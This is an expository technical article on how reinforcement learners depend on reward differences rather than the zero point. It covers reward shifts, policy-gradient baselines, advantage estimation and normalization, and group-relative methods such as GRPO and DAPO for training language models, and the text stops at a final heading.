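# Baselines, advantages and reward normalization: how far artificial learners use only reward differences

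## Reward, value and the question of the zero point

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries things out and learns from numerical grades for the results. Researchers have used it to train programs that play board games and Atari video games, robot controllers and, in recent years, the language models behind chatbots. The grade is usually called a *reward*, and the designer of the task decides whether it is positive, negative or zero. A chess program might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. A robot in a maze might receive −1 for each step it takes before it gets out.

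Most systems subtract an expected level from the rewards, or rescale them, before learning from them, so that the learning rule uses how much better or worse the outcome was than some reference. A result above expectation then counts as good even if every reward in the task is negative. The question of the zero point is whether anything in such a learner depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, or only on the differences between rewards.

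### The learner and its task

The standard model of the task is the Markov decision process. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines it with a set of states, such as the positions on a chessboard, and a set of actions. At each step the learner takes an action in its current state. The environment then moves to a next state, possibly with some randomness, and gives a reward that may depend on the old state, the action and the new state.

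A single reward matters less than what it leads to, so the learner's goal is the *return*, the sum of rewards from a given moment on. Usually later rewards count for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

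A *policy*, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Its *value function*, V(s), is the expected return from state s when the learner follows that policy. A second version, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Averaging V over the possible starting states gives a single number, J(π), which ranks all policies. An optimal policy is one with the highest J(π).

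The Bellman equation relates the value of a state to the value of the state that follows. The value of a state equals the expected reward for the next step plus γ times the expected value of the following state. A learner can use this relation to correct its estimates before a game ends. It can compare its estimate for the current state with the reward it has just received plus γ times its estimate for the next state, and move the first number toward the second.

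One family of methods estimates the value of each action and uses those estimates to choose what to do. In Q-learning, for example, the learner keeps an estimate of Q for every action, in a table or a neural network, and adjusts these estimates slightly after each step. It mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks one at random so that it also tries neglected actions. Its policy comes from comparing the estimates and is not stored separately.

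The other family, *policy gradient* methods, adjusts the policy directly. In the simplest version, the learner keeps a numerical preference for each action, and the softmax formula turns these preferences into probabilities. After sampling an action and seeing the return, the learner changes the preferences in proportion to the return, making that action more probable if the return is positive and less probable if it is negative. The preferences are not estimates of reward, and adding 1,000 to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Many current systems combine the two families by pairing a policy that learns by gradient with a *critic* that estimates the value function and supplies the reference level.

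### Shifting and scaling the rewards

A *reward shift* adds the same constant c to every reward. The *reward scale* is a positive factor k that multiplies every reward.

The simplest possible choice has one state and two actions. If action A gives a reward of 10 and action B gives 11, B is better by 1. Subtracting 21 from both rewards turns them from gains into losses, −11 and −10, but B is still better by 1. Doubling the original rewards gives 20 and 22, so B is still better, now by 2. Multiplying the rewards by a negative number would reverse the ranking.

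The same holds over many steps. If a task lasts exactly N steps and the learner does not discount, a shift adds Nc to the return whatever the learner does. In a discounted task that never ends, it adds c + γc + γ²c and so on, so that every policy's score changes by the same amount:

$$J'(\pi) = J(\pi) + \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.9, a policy that always takes A scores 100 and one that always takes B scores 110. Shifting every reward by −21 lowers these scores by 210, to −110 and −100. Every policy that mixes the two actions also loses 210, so the ranking of policies does not change. Scaling multiplies every score by k. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) treats it as a known fact of optimal control that neither operation changes the best policy.

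The order of the rewards alone does not determine which action is best. Suppose one action gives a certain reward of 10 and another gives either 0 or 21 with even odds. The gamble averages 10.5, so it is the better choice. If the 21 is changed to 11, the three rewards keep their order, but the gamble averages only 5.5 and the certain reward is better. The choice depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards, which stay the same when all the rewards are shifted by a constant or multiplied by a positive one.

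For endless discounted tasks, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that two reward functions rank all policies alike if and only if a combination of three kinds of change turns one into the other. The first is positive scaling. The second moves reward among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same, as when a sure 10 becomes a coin flip between 0 and 20. The third is potential shaping, from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). It assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s), the potential, to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run these additions cancel, except for −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can influence.

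A constant shift does not appear in that list because it is a case of potential shaping. If every state has the same potential, −c/(1 − γ), shaping adds exactly c to the reward at each step. For the shift of −21 with γ = 0.9, the potential is 210 everywhere, and 0.9 × 210 − 210 = −21. Skalse and colleagues require the potential to be zero in terminal states, where an episode ends, and a nonzero constant potential cannot meet that condition. A constant shift can therefore change the best policy when the length of an episode depends on what the learner does.

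Two reward functions can have the same best action but rank the other actions differently. If three actions have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 under one function and 1, 0 and 2 under another, the third action is best under both, but the order of the first two is reversed. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive constant, preserves the whole ranking as well as the best action.

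### Learning from differences alone

Some researchers have taken the invariance as a design principle. Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2026), in *Relative Value Learning*, argue that since actions are chosen by comparison, the absolute level of a value function has no meaning for behavior, and that a critic which estimates it is learning something superfluous. Their critic takes two states and estimates only the difference between their values, Δ(s, u) = V(s) − V(u). Subtracting one state's Bellman equation from the other's gives a rule for learning it:

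$$\Delta(s,u) = r(s) - r(u) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(s',u')\right]$$

Here r(s) is the expected reward in state s under the policy, and s′ and u′ are the states that follow s and u. Any constant added to all rewards cancels in the first two terms. The paper proves that applying the rule repeatedly converges to the true differences. It then uses this critic in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. On 49 Atari games, this version was competitive with standard PPO.

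That is decent evidence that a critic can do without an absolute level in tasks of this kind. Zero may still play a part, though, because the method has to treat the ends of episodes separately. The value of a terminal state is zero by definition, so the difference between an ordinary state and a terminal one is the ordinary state's absolute value, which the critic lacks. The method therefore rewrites the learning targets in terms of observed rewards and differences between non-terminal states.

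### Why the zero point attracts attention

If only reward differences matter, a learner might seem to need no negative rewards, since its designer could add a large enough constant to make every reward positive without changing the best behavior. People who care about suffering have noticed that this resembles a much older hope of abolishing it. The philosopher David Pearce has argued since his 1995 manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative* that humanity could and should do so. The EA Forum's *David Pearce* page summarizes his proposal as replacing the motivational systems that evolution produced with "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss". The creatures he imagines would still feel better or worse as things went well or badly, but their experience would always stay above zero. In an interview with Ludwig Raal, he called this "a more civilized signaling system". Brian Tomasik,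 writing on the website Reducing Suffering, asks why animals have both pleasure and pain when shifting all rewards equally would not change the optimal behavior of a simple agent with a fixed lifespan. Whether a negative number in a computer has anything to do with pain is a separate question. But any argument from the mathematics to feelings has to begin with a claim about what shifting the rewards leaves unchanged, and there is more than one such claim.

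### Same best policy, same expected update, same course of learning

It helps to keep these apart by name.

1. *Same best policy.* The policies that were optimal before the change to the rewards are the optimal ones after it. This is a fact about the task, and it would hold if nobody ever built a learner.
2. *Same expected update.* A learner in a given condition makes the same adjustment on average, where the average runs over everything it might happen to sample next. This is a fact about a learning rule.
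3. *Same course of learning.* A learner that starts from the same place and has the same luck goes through the same sequence of policies, at the same speed, and ends up in the same place.

Adding a constant to every reward can change the course of learning even when the best policy stays the same. In the two-action example, B is the better action whether the rewards for A and B are 10 and 11 or −11 and −10. A crude learner might store the last reward from each action, starting with zero for both, and always take the action with the higher stored value, breaking ties in favor of A. With rewards of 10 and 11, it tries A, stores 10, and never tries B, because 10 is higher than B's initial zero. With rewards of −11 and −10, it tries A, stores −11, and switches to B, whose stored value is still zero. It then stores −10 for B and stays with B, because −10 is higher than −11.

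The difference comes from the zeros in the slots, which were pessimistic guesses in one task and optimistic in the other. If the second learner had started with −21 in both slots, it would have repeated the first learner's mistake. So a shift is harmless here only if the starting estimates shift too. Larger learners show the effect as well. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) describes a toy task that pays +1 at the goal and gives no useful reward elsewhere. Adding a constant to the reward helped the learner find the optimal policy faster without changing that policy.

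Policy gradient methods have no such slots, and adding a constant to every reward preserves their expected update, but it can still change the course of learning. Suppose a learner chooses actions A and B with probability one half each, with a step size of 1. The simplest rule changes B's preference by half the reward when the learner samples B, and by minus half the reward when it samples A. With rewards of 10 for A and 11 for B, B's preference rises by 5.5 if the learner samples B and falls by 5 if it samples A. The average is +0.25, a small push toward the better action. With rewards of −11 for A and −10 for B, sampling B lowers B's preference by 5 and sampling A raises it by 5.5. The average is still +0.25, but each individual sample, which is all a real learner gets, now moves the policy in the opposite direction.

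Höftmann and colleagues encountered a milder form of this problem. Their critic's values have no absolute level, so they set the value of the first state in each stretch of play to zero. This shifts every estimate of an action's merit by an amount that does not depend on the action, and they prove that the shift leaves the average policy update unchanged. A large shift can make individual updates noisier, however, so they added a procedure that reduces it by comparing the starting states of different stretches.

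Multiplying every reward by ten makes every policy gradient update ten times as large but leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration* compensates for such scaling by pairing a reward multiplied by k with a learning rate divided by k. For the simple rule above, this reproduces the original course of learning exactly, given the same random draws. If the learning rate is not adjusted, the best policy stays the same, but the learner takes steps ten times as long, which may speed up learning or make it overshoot.

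## Baselines and advantages in policy-gradient learning

Adding a constant to every reward leaves a policy gradient method's average update alone but changes each sampled update, sometimes reversing its sign. A *baseline*, a reference level that the learner subtracts from the return before it updates the policy, can remove this second effect. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, included one in the family of rules he named REINFORCE. For a policy with an adjustable parameter θ, the rule changes θ after each action by

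$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a)$$

Here α is the step size, r is the reward, b is the baseline and π(a) is the probability the policy gave the action it took. Moving θ in the direction of the last factor makes that action more likely. The update therefore makes the action more likely when r is above b and less likely when r is below b.

### Why the average update does not change

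Take a single choice among several actions, where action a pays r(a). The expected reward is the sum of π(a)r(a) over all actions, and its gradient is the sum of r(a)∇π(a), because the rewards themselves do not depend on θ. The learner cannot compute that sum, since it sees the reward of only one action at a time. But ∇π(a) equals π(a)∇log π(a), so the gradient is also an average over actions drawn from the policy:

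$$\nabla J = \sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r\,\nabla \log \pi(a)\right]$$

One sample of r∇log π(a) is therefore a noisy estimate of the gradient that is right on average. Subtracting a baseline takes b∇log π(a) away from each sample, and the average of that term is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[b\,\nabla \log \pi(a)\right] = b\sum_a \pi(a)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(a)}{\pi(a)} = b\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

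The probabilities always add up to 1, so if a change in θ raises some of them, it must lower others by the same total amount. The changes therefore sum to zero, and they still do when each is multiplied by the same constant.

The derivation moves b outside the sum, which is valid only if b is the same whichever action the learner samples. If the baseline were the reward of the sampled action itself, r − b would always be zero and the learner would never update. Any baseline fixed before the action is sampled is valid. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proves the result for tasks with many steps, where the baseline may be any function of the current state and all earlier states and actions. Williams suggested a running average of past rewards that leaves out the current one. Language-model training often uses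 the average score of several answers to the same prompt, which a later section covers.

### Two actions that pay 10 and 11

Take the earlier choice between A, which pays 10, and B, which pays 11, and let a single parameter θ set the probability of B through the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The factor ∇log π is then 1 − p after B and −p after A. At θ = 0 both actions have probability one half, so the factor is +0.5 or −0.5. With a step size of 1, the updates to θ are:

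| Rewards of A and B | Baseline | Update after A | Update after B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | none | −5 | +5.5 | +0.25 |
| 10 and 11 | 10.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| −11 and −10 | none | +5.5 | −5 | +0.25 |
| −11 and −10 | −10.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The true gradient is p(1 − p) times the difference between the rewards, which is also 0.25. All four learners are therefore correct on average, but their individual updates can be very different. With positive rewards and no baseline, the first update takes the probability of B from 0.5 to either 0.996 or 0.007, depending on which action came up. At 0.007, the learner will choose B about once in 150 tries. With the baseline, the first update always takes the probability of B to 0.56, and the updates are identical for positive and negative rewards.

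Williams described the first case in general terms. If the reward is always positive and b is zero, a two-action learner follows a biased random walk and has some chance of settling on the worse action. With any baseline between the two rewards, every update moves it toward the better action. For example, a baseline of 10.9 gives updates of +0.45 after A and +0.05 after B. Williams saw a similar failure in simulations of a learner that searches along a line by drawing points from a bell curve and adjusting the curve's center and width. With rewards that were never negative and no baseline, the width could shrink to zero before the center reached any peak in the reward.

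The shift cancels only if the baseline shifts by the same amount. If all rewards drop by 21 while the baseline is still 10.5, the updates become +10.75 after A and −10.25 after B, until the running average catches up.

### The baseline with the least noise

Williams's theorem holds for every baseline and so gives no reason to prefer one, as he pointed out himself. The usual criterion is the variance of the update. Write g for ∇log π(a). The variance of (r − b)g is the average of (r − b)²g² minus the square of the average update, and the second part does not depend on b. Setting the derivative of the first part to zero gives

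$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[g^2\, r\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[g^2\right]}$$

The constant baseline that minimizes variance, b*, is an average of the rewards in which an action counts for more if sampling it would move the policy further. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the many-step version and show that any other constant baseline b adds E[g²](b − b*)² to the variance. In the example with rewards of 10 and 11, using no baseline adds 0.25 × 10.5², or about 28. If both rewards were 1,000 higher, it would add about 255,000, even though the better action would still be better by 1.

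If every state gives the same reward c, all policies perform equally well and the true gradient is zero. Yet Greensmith and colleagues show in the conference version of their paper that a gradient estimate built from the true discounted values, which all equal c/(1 − γ), still fluctuates around zero. Subtracting c/(1 − γ) from each value makes every estimate exactly zero.

The value function can differ from the minimum-variance baseline because it weights each action's return by that action's probability alone. In *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Weaver and Tao (2013) recount a 1990 result by Peter Dayan for two actions, in which the best baseline weights each action's reward by the probability of the *other* action. The two averages agree when both probabilities are one half. Suppose the reward is 10 for A and 11 for B, and the learner has improved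 enough to pick B 90% of the time. The expected reward is 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 10 = 10.9, but the minimum-variance baseline is 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.1. With a baseline of 10.1, the update is +0.09 after either action, so there is no noise. With 10.9, the update is +0.01 after B and +0.81 after A. The average is still 0.09, but most of it comes from the occasional choice of A.

In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) explain that the value tends to lie above b* as learning proceeds because good actions become likely, and likely actions have small gradients, so b* gives them little weight. Chung and colleagues also found that baselines with the same variance can lead to quite different learning, which is discussed in a later section.

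The loss from using a plain average as the baseline depends on the task. Weaver and Tao subtract a constant from the reward at every step, and prove that the best such constant approaches the long-run average reward as the discount factor γ approaches 1. In their three-state test problem, the best constant went from about 0.6 times the average reward at γ = 0.4 to very nearly the average at γ = 0.99. Greensmith and colleagues show that the average value can be a suboptimal baseline. The two results are compatible because the return multiplies the per-step gap between the best constant and the average reward by 1/(1 − γ), which grows as fast as the gap shrinks. The average is a good choice when the squared gradient and the value are nearly independent, which they are not in the example with B at 90%.

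Most systems still use a value function or an average, in part because b* requires the size of the gradient for every sample. In a large network, the obvious way to get these sizes is an extra pass through the network, which roughly doubles the computation for that part of training. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to get them in one pass for language models. Its baseline formula also covers answers generated by an older copy of the policy, weighting each answer by how much more or less likely the current policy is to give it. When the answers come from the current policy, the formula reduces to b*, and if all the gradients are also about the same size, it reduces to the plain average.

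### Advantages over several steps

When an action has consequences over many steps, the return takes the place of the reward, and the usual baseline is the value of the state in which the learner acted. The *advantage* of an action is what remains:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) weighted by the policy's action probabilities, so the advantages in any state, weighted the same way, add up to zero. Unless every action the policy might take is equally good, some must have negative advantages, even if all the rewards are positive. In the two-action example with even odds, A has an advantage of −0.5 and B of +0.5, whether the rewards are gains or losses. If the learner picks B 99% of the time, B's advantage falls to 0.01 and A's becomes −0.99. A competent learner therefore gets negative signals less often, but they are larger relative to the positive ones.

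The learner has to estimate the advantage from what happened. The simplest estimate is the *temporal-difference error*, which compares the value of a state with the reward and the value of the next state:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If the critic's values are correct, this equals the advantage on average. If they are wrong, it can be biased. The opposite extreme is to wait for the end of the episode and subtract V(s) from the whole discounted return. Errors in the critic then cause no bias, since V(s) acts purely as a baseline, but the estimate picks up the randomness of every later step. Schulman and colleagues proposed *generalized advantage estimation*, a compromise that takes a weighted average of the estimates that look one, two, three or more steps ahead. The weights shrink by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, for each additional step. The average simplifies to

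$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

In an example episode of three steps, γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, so γλ = 0.45. The rewards are 2, 0 and 12, and the critic's value estimates for the three states are 9, 10 and 10. The value after the last step is zero.

| Step | Reward | Temporal-difference error | Estimated advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
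| 1 | 2 | 2 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 2 | 2 + 0.45 × (−0.1) = 1.955 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | −1 + 0.45 × 2 = −0.1 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 + 0 − 10 = 2 | 2 |

The estimates are easiest to compute from the bottom up, since each is that step's own error plus 0.45 times the estimate below it. With λ = 0, the first estimate would be the first error, 2. With λ = 1, it would be the discounted return minus the critic's value, 11.72 − 9 = 2.72. The second action gets a slightly negative estimate even though no reward in the episode is negative.

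### Normalizing advantages across a batch

Implementations of PPO usually add another step. They collect a batch of advantages, subtract the batch mean and divide by the batch standard deviation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula as

$$\tilde{A}_t = \frac{\hat{A}_t - \mu_A}{\sigma_A + \epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The purpose is to keep the size of the updates steady. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, the scale of the advantages drifts during training, because the policy changes, because rewards may be rare or frequent, and because the critic makes errors. Large advantages can make the updates too aggressive, and small ones can slow learning down.

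A batch with advantages of 4, 2, 1 and 1 has a mean advantage of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.22. Normalization changes these advantages to 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The last two actions did better than the critic's estimate, but the update makes them less likely because their advantages were below the batch mean.

After this step, adding a constant to all the advantages in a batch or multiplying them by a positive number has no effect, apart from the tiny effect of ε. The division therefore discards the absolute size of the reward differences, which an ordinary baseline keeps, and preserves only their relative sizes within the batch. If a batch contains one sample of A, with reward 10, and one of B, with reward 11, their normalized advantages are −1 and +1. They would still be −1 and +1 if B's reward were 1,000.

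*Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that normalizing advantages within a batch, unlike subtracting a proper baseline, can change the direction of the gradient. One reason is that the batch mean and standard deviation depend on the actions in the batch. Another is that many implementations normalize each small minibatch separately, so a minibatch whose advantages barely differ gets the same overall weight as one whose advantages differ widely. Small minibatches also give noisy estimates of the mean and standard deviation. *Muesli* (2021) describes a method that divides advantages by a running estimate of their standard deviation, and notes that the normalized advantages do not become small even when the policy is close to optimal. The method therefore relies on a shrinking step size to converge.

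### The critic still has to learn the level

Subtracting 20 from each reward in the three-step episode changes the rewards to −18, −20 and −8. If the critic adjusts correctly, its values for the three states fall from 9, 10 and 10 to −45.2, −28 and −10. The temporal-difference errors are still 2, −1 and 2, so the advantages are also unchanged. The shift doesn't affect the policy update, but only because the critic's values have changed to compensate. In an endless task with γ = 0.99, shifting every reward by 1 shifts every value the critic has to learn by 100.

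Schulman and colleagues show that shaping rewards with a potential Φ subtracts Φ(s) from both Q(s, a) and V(s), so the advantage, which is their difference, stays the same for every policy. If Φ is the value function itself, the new value function is zero everywhere. The critic would then have nothing left to learn, but the designer would already need to know the value function that the critic is supposed to estimate.

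Until the critic adjusts to a change in reward level, the change affects the policy update. If the rewards in the example drop by 20 and the critic keeps its old values, the errors become −18, −21 and −18, and the estimated advantages become about −31.1, −29.1 and −18, so all three actions look bad. Normalizing the batch only partly corrects this, because early steps accumulate more of the error than late ones. The normalized advantages are about −0.87, −0.53 and 1.40, whereas a correct critic would have given 0.68, −1.41 and 0.73. As a result, the first action becomes less likely when it should become more likely. In this fixed-length episode, the offset at each step before normalization is the same whatever the learner does, so it acts as a bad baseline and adds only noise. When the critic's errors differ between the states that different actions lead to, the estimates with λ below 1 are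 also biased.

Experiments with PPO and similar methods suggest that this burden on the critic matters in practice, although they mostly concern the scale of the rewards, not their level. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) examined an earlier finding that multiplying rewards by a suitable constant is crucial to PPO's success, even though PPO later normalizes its advantages. Its hypothesis is that scaling brings the rewards into line with the critic's initial values. Without scaling, the rewards are much larger than the critic's estimates, so the advantages mostly reflect raw reward. Rescaling changed the distribution of advantages, including its center and smoothness, most in three simulated walking and hopping tasks. The paper leaves open whether better initial values for the critic would have the same effect.

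*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a large comparison of design choices on simulated bodies, found that normalizing advantages in each minibatch made little difference to performance. Normalizing the value function mattered much more. It was crucial for HalfCheetah and Humanoid, helped slightly with two other bodies, and significantly hurt performance on a fifth, Walker2d. The paper tentatively attributes this to a change in how fast the critic learns. *Muesli* also had to treat the critic separately. Even after normalizing the advantages, it needed to transform the reward and value predictions, because the errors in those predictions could depend on the scale of the rewards.

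## Comparing answers within a group when training language models

When a language model learns from rewards, the prompt is the state, and the whole answer can count as a single action. In math and programming tasks, a program often checks the finished answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. PPO would train a critic to predict that reward, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that the critic is typically as large as the language model. A less resource-intensive way to get a baseline is to have the model answer the same prompt several times and compare the answers.

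Leave-one-out REINFORCE, or RLOO, compares each answer with the average of the others. If a group has G answers with rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of answer i is

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j$$

*Back to Basics* (2024) argues for using the method on language models and credits it to a 2019 proposal by Wouter Kool and colleagues. The baseline doesn't depend on the answer it is applied to, so Williams's theorem applies and the average update is correct.

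Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, subtracts the mean of the whole group, μ, and then divides by the group's standard deviation, σ:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Including the answer's own reward in the baseline is harmless here, although it appears to violate the theorem's condition. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that R_i − μ is always (G − 1)/G times the leave-one-out advantage. With eight answers, every advantage is seven eighths of its leave-one-out value, which a slightly larger step size offsets. The substantive difference between the two methods is the division by σ.

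Both methods use only reward differences. The difference between an answer's reward and the group mean is the average of its differences from every reward in the group, including its own. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the mean-centered update from differences between pairs of answers, without assuming that the current policy generated them.

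### One right answer in eight

Suppose the model answers a prompt eight times and gets it right once. The designer could code the outcomes in several ways, and GRPO gives the same advantages for all of them:

| Reward for wrong and right | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of the right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| −1 and 0 | −0.875 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
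| −1 and +1 | −0.75 | 0.661 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

A designer who never gives a negative reward and one who never gives a positive reward would therefore train the same model. RLOO cancels the shift in rewards but not the change in scale, so its advantages are +1 and −0.14 under each of the first two codings and twice those values under the third.

If seven answers are right and one is wrong, the numbers swap. Each right answer gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. (Some implementations divide by G − 1 instead of G when they compute the standard deviation, which turns 2.65 and 0.38 into 2.47 and 0.35.)

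### When every answer gets the same reward

If all eight answers are wrong, each reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so implementations set every advantage to zero. The same happens if all eight are right. The update therefore doesn't distinguish total failure from total success, even when the designer has coded wrong answers as −1 and right answers as +1.

If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the chance of such a uniform group is

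$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If each answer is correct with probability p, the chance that a group of G = 8 answers is uniform, meaning all right or all wrong, is under 1% when p is one half and about 66% when p is 5%. With RLOO, uniform groups don't bias the learner, because the gradient estimate averaged over all possible groups is still the true gradient. But only mixed groups contribute to that gradient, so most of the model's attempts at a hard prompt fall in groups that change nothing.

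This affects a large share of prompts. Bay and Yearick used published solve rates for about 215,000 math problems, each attempted 64 times by the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated that 59% of groups would be uniform (all right or all wrong) with four answers per prompt, 44% with eight and 17% with 64. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four from one training run on grade-school math. About 55% were all wrong and 14% all right. Larger groups don't solve the problem when the questions are hard. In *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025), with 16 answers per prompt, nearly 45% of groups were all wrong early in training and about 35% still were at the end.

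Average accuracy poorly predicts how often all answers in a group will receive the same reward. Using pairs of answers, Nie and colleagues found a mean success rate of 32.5%. If all prompts were equally hard, both answers would be right or both wrong in 56% of pairs. The measured figure was 90%, because the model almost always or almost never solved most prompts.

A uniform group can also harm training if the reward has a second component. *EFRame* (2025) notes that when all answers are wrong, a small bonus for brevity decides the comparison, so GRPO reinforces the shorter wrong answers. Dividing by σ makes this worse because it scales even a tiny bonus up to the usual size. Partial credit causes a similar problem. If three answers score −1 and a fourth scores −0.5, the fourth gets a positive advantage even though it failed. *CoRPO* (2025) argues that a failed answer should never get a positive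 advantage.

### Dropping the uniform groups

*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses *dynamic sampling*: it discards uniform groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. Its developers added their techniques to GRPO one at a time, and adding this one last raised the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. That is a large gain, but its size may depend on the order in which they added the techniques.

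Dynamic sampling requires generating more answers. If the model keeps answering a prompt until it has at least one right and one wrong answer, *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that it will need 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average, where p is the success rate. That is 3 attempts at a success rate of 50% but about 20 at 5%. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports having to generate up to three to nine times more samples per batch. *DAPO* argues that a few very long answers usually take up most of the generation time anyway, and reports that its own run reached the same performance sooner with dynamic sampling.

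Other results are less favorable to dynamic sampling. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), it held back further improvement once accuracy had peaked at around step 75. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that on hard prompts, dynamic sampling raises the average penalty for a wrong answer much more than the average credit for a right one. Without it, most wrong answers to a hard prompt are in all-wrong groups and have an advantage of zero. Dynamic sampling drops those groups, so the zeros no longer lower the average penalty. The average credit changes much less because right answers to hard prompts were nearly always in mixed groups already.

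Dynamic sampling also treats all-wrong and all-right groups alike, discarding both. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this steers training toward prompts of middling difficulty, and it gives hard prompts more attempts instead. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) replaces one answer in an all-wrong group with an earlier right answer to the same prompt, if there is one.

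### Putting a fixed reference back

A different remedy is to stop judging answers only against each other. Nie and colleagues give every right answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, whatever the rest of the group did. With four answers per prompt, this reached 73.8% on a grade-school math test, averaged over seven runs, against 28.4% for a group-mean method and 25.5% for the untrained model. (They call the group-mean method DrGRPO, but unlike the Dr. GRPO described below, it divides by the standard deviation.)

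Differences in the average update can't explain most of that gap. Giving +1 and −1 is the same as subtracting a constant baseline of one half from a 0/1 reward and doubling the result, so the average update for each prompt is twice the true gradient. The group-mean method's average update points the same way, and at a success rate of 25% it is about 70% as large. Nie and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of groups that contribute to the update. As evidence, they tested a third method that gave answers in uniform groups an advantage of only ±1/4. It reached 45.9% even though its average update was smaller than the group-mean method's.

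Larger groups helped even more. With eight answers per prompt instead of four, the group-mean method rose from 28.4% to 81.7%, while the fixed reference reached 85.8%. So the fixed reference helped a great deal with groups of four but much less with groups of eight. These results are for one model on one fairly easy set of problems.

Fixed advantages can also harm training. When every answer in a group is wrong, the model learns what to avoid but not what to do instead, and making those few answers less likely may just make other wrong answers more likely. *NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that fixed advantages of −1 for wrong answers and +0.1 for right ones could make training collapse.

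Their own method keeps GRPO's normalization but adds an imaginary answer with the highest possible reward to every group before computing the mean and standard deviation. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, the rewards become eight zeros and a one, so the mean is 1/9, the standard deviation is about 0.314, and each wrong answer gets an advantage of about −0.35. The group therefore now produces an update. If all eight are right, the imaginary answer doesn't change the mean or standard deviation, so every advantage is still zero and there is no update.

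The gains were small. On the 2025 AIME, the model trained with NGRPO solved 10.9% of problems on a single attempt, compared with 10.0% for those trained with GRPO and DAPO. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 60%, compared with 53.3% for the others. NGRPO also limits updates from wrong answers more tightly than updates from right ones, so the imaginary answer may not account for all of the gains.

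Both remedies need a point on the reward scale that doesn't move with the learner's own performance, but neither needs zero to have a special meaning. If a designer coded wrong and right as −1 and 0 instead of 0 and 1, the imaginary answer would get 0 instead of 1, and NGRPO's advantages would be the same. The fixed reference would likewise move from one half to minus one half.

### Medians and subgroups

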